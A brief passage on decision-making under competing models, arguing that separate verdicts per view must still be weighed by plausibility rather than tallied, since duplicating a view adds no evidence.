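Separate verdicts describe each view more accurately than a single number could, but they don't give an overall answer, so a government that has to choose must still decide which views to trust. It shouldn't simply count how many views favor each scenario, because the views aren't equally plausible, and adding another version of one view would change the count without adding evidence.
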